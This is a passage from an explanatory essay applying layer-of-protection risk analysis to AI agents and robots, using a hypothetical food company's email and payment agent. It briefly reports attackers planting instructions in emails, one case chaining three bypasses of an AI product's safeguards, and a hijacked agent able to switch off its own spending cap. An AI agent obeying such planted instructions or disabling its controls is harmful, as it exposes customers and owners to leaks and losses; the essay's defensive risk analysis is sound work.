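*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the three safety layers of an imaginary caregiving robot success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. It supports the 0.95 with a published system that identified 90.1% of the relevant rules in a set of web tasks, which are very different from physical care such as lifting a patient out of bed. The paper says it is illustrating its formulas, not certifying a real robot.

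Those three numbers also show how much depends on what the layers do. If any one of them could prevent the accident alone, and they failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.0004

If the robot were safe only when all three worked, the chance of trouble would be

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.21

which is over 500 times as high. Someone who copied the success rates without checking which case applied could therefore make a much worse mistake than any error in the rates themselves.

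Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) make the most developed attempt for agents in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. They trace how a failure travels through a system, for example from a corrupted sensor reading through a delayed calculation to an unsafe movement. They then divide the chance of catastrophe without controls by the chance with controls. For their simulated warehouse robot, the chance of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second is about 77% without controls and about 51% with them, a ratio of 1.527.

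A control that is not on the path of the failure doesn't change the ratio, which is why the card cap gets no credit against a misdirected email. Karim and colleagues allow analysts to multiply the benefits of several controls only where their effects are roughly separate, and require a joint model where they overlap. The robot's final risk score is 2,563,283, with no unit. Karim and colleagues say readers should use such scores only to compare one system with another, not to estimate loss.

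### Attackers who choose their moment

Both scenarios for the food company involve honest mistakes. A stranger planting instructions in an email is a separate cause, and people in industrial security have long disagreed about whether anyone can assign a frequency to such attacks.

Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) reviewed six safety analysis methods for the United States Department of Energy in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*. They found that layer of protection analysis overlooks deliberate cyber attacks, and that all six methods assume the safeguards will stay effective. They also note that analysts often discard accidents that need several independent failures, because such failures so rarely coincide by chance. An attacker can cause these failures together on purpose, as Aim Security's researchers did when they combined three ways past Microsoft's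 safeguards in a single email.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes several independent layers of defence as advisable but unlikely to be sufficient on their own, because the approach focuses on accidents.

*Cyber LOPA* is the fullest attempt to extend the method to cover attackers. Its example is a chemical reactor that can overflow. The control system and the safety system are separate machines, but a data cable connects them, and the safety system accepts whatever data arrives on it. An attacker who takes over the control system can therefore reach the safety system too, so the analyst can't multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent. Including attacks in the calculation raised the risk reduction required of the safety system from a factor of 113 to a factor of 500.

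The calculation is weak because nobody can estimate an attacker's chances to the nearest thousandth. The required factor of 500 depends on a 0.003 probability that an attacker breaks into the safety system directly and a 0.0426 probability that he gets in through the control system. When the researchers revised these to 0.004 and 0.03, the factor rose to 643, even though the cable had become safer.

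The paper reports the objection that the rate of attacks is "very difficult, if not impossible" to estimate. It responds that an analyst can estimate attacks by insiders from the number of employees with access and the hours they work. For attacks by outsiders, it suggests a range of values based on how well known the company is and what is happening in its country. An engineer who distrusts these estimates can vary the rate and see how much the result changes. This last suggestion is the most convincing because it can reveal that a design is safe only if the guessed rate happens to be right.

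Defenders of quantification also argue for consistency. According to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber-physical risk*, a plant has one set of risk criteria whatever the source of the risk. A burst reactor kills the same people whether a valve stuck or an attacker closed it, so managers need both risks on one scale. Industrial Cyber's *Stop surfing “solution hypes”, and start OT security engineering* recommends combining statistics with expert judgement to do this. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* calls on risk managers to quantify the risks of AI agents too, instead of reacting to headlines. These are good reasons to want a number, but they don't make one available.

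The critics have no complete replacement either. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, describes traditional probability as a problem in security and favors measuring how difficult a system is to attack. It acknowledges that no one has a working measure of this difficulty yet.

The engineering textbook *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) describes a more practical approach. It starts with the accidents that a plant's engineers have already listed and identifies those in which an attack could disable the safeguards. The plant then adds a safeguard that no attacker can reach through a computer, such as a relief valve or a mechanical trip, or sets a level of computer security based on the consequences. Those security levels are qualitative, so the plant doesn't need to estimate a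 failure probability for them.

The food company can likewise ask, for each of its layers, whether somebody who controlled the agent could switch it off. If the agent holds the account's secret key, they could switch off the card cap, so the cap's probability of failing against a hijacked agent is close to 1, however rarely it fails by accident. They couldn't switch off an allowlist on a mail server that the agent can't administer. The owner's approval protects against a hijacked agent only if the agent has no other way to send mail.

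### Harm that is hard to grade

A frequency is useful only when a company also knows how bad the outcome is. A chemical company typically decides in advance how often it can accept a release of a certain size or an accident of a certain cost, then adds layers of protection until the calculated frequency is within that limit.

Overpayments fit this scheme. If each one costs $5,000 (an invented figure), 0.05 overpayments a year cost an average of $250, and the owner can decide whether another safeguard is worth buying. A leaked customer list might cost $1,000 in apologies or $500,000 if customers leave and sue. At 0.5 disclosures a year, the average annual loss is between $500 and $250,000, a range too wide to help the owner much in deciding how much to spend.

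Some chemical companies had a similar difficulty, because the number of deaths from a leak depends on who is nearby. Several of the people who developed layer of protection analysis avoided guessing that number by grading the amount and condition of the released material. The food company could grade disclosures in the same way, by the number of customers in the file, the kind of data and whether the recipient was a stranger. It can observe all three when the disclosure happens, whereas lawsuits may take years.

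This doesn't work for defamation, where one false sentence can do more damage than a long article. Contracts are easier because a commitment usually has a price and a duration. But the sum promised can differ greatly from the sum owed, as it did with the $96,000 packaging contract.

It also matters whose losses are counted. The food company may accept one false accusation in 20 years, since it would pay for a correction and carry on, but the accused supplier never agreed to that rate. A company that counts only its own losses will underrate nearly every harm to outsiders, and better failure rates would not correct this.

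### Comparing instead of predicting

Bridges and colleagues don't trust the method's results as predictions either. They say that any input may be ten times too high or too low, and that the errors tend to go in the same direction because one management looks after all the equipment. They cite the nuclear industry as a warning, saying it calculated a rate of one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, more than 500 times the calculated rate. They consider any calculated frequency below one in 10,000 years meaningless.

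Their advice is to disbelieve the numbers and believe the comparison between alternatives. The food company's calculation shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, except that no probability can exceed 1:

| Scenario | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment | 0.00005 a year | 0.05 a year | 10 a year |
| File to the wrong recipient, no allowlist | 0.05 a year | 5 a year | 100 a year |

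The company can compare the two scenarios even though these ranges are nearly useless as predictions. Both scenarios have the same number of errors and the same approver, so those inputs cancel. The only remaining difference is the card cap, which fails between one time in ten and one time in a thousand. Disclosures are therefore between 10 and 1,000 times as frequent as overpayments, whatever the true error rate. This assumes that the agent makes both kinds of error equally often and that the owner is equally bad at spotting them, and the company would want to check both assumptions.

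The same approach can rank ways of spending the next week's effort:

| Change | Disclosures to the wrong recipient |
|---|---|
| None | 5 a year |
| Halve the daily email quota | 5 a year |
| Halve the agent's attachment errors | 2.5 a year |
| Halve the share of errors that the owner misses | 2.5 a year |
| Add an allowlist that fails one time in ten | 0.5 a year |

Bridges and colleagues complain that companies neglect the cause of an accident and put their effort into the safeguards that come after it. Here, the company could keep the customer list in a folder that the agent can't open. The agent would still misaddress emails, but it couldn't attach the list, so no later safeguard would have to stop the list from being sent.

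The quota's rank doesn't depend on any of the estimates, but the allowlist's does. If more than half of the agent's wrong recipients are already on the allowlist, the company would do better to halve the errors. It can find out by checking the addresses on last year's misdirected emails against the list.
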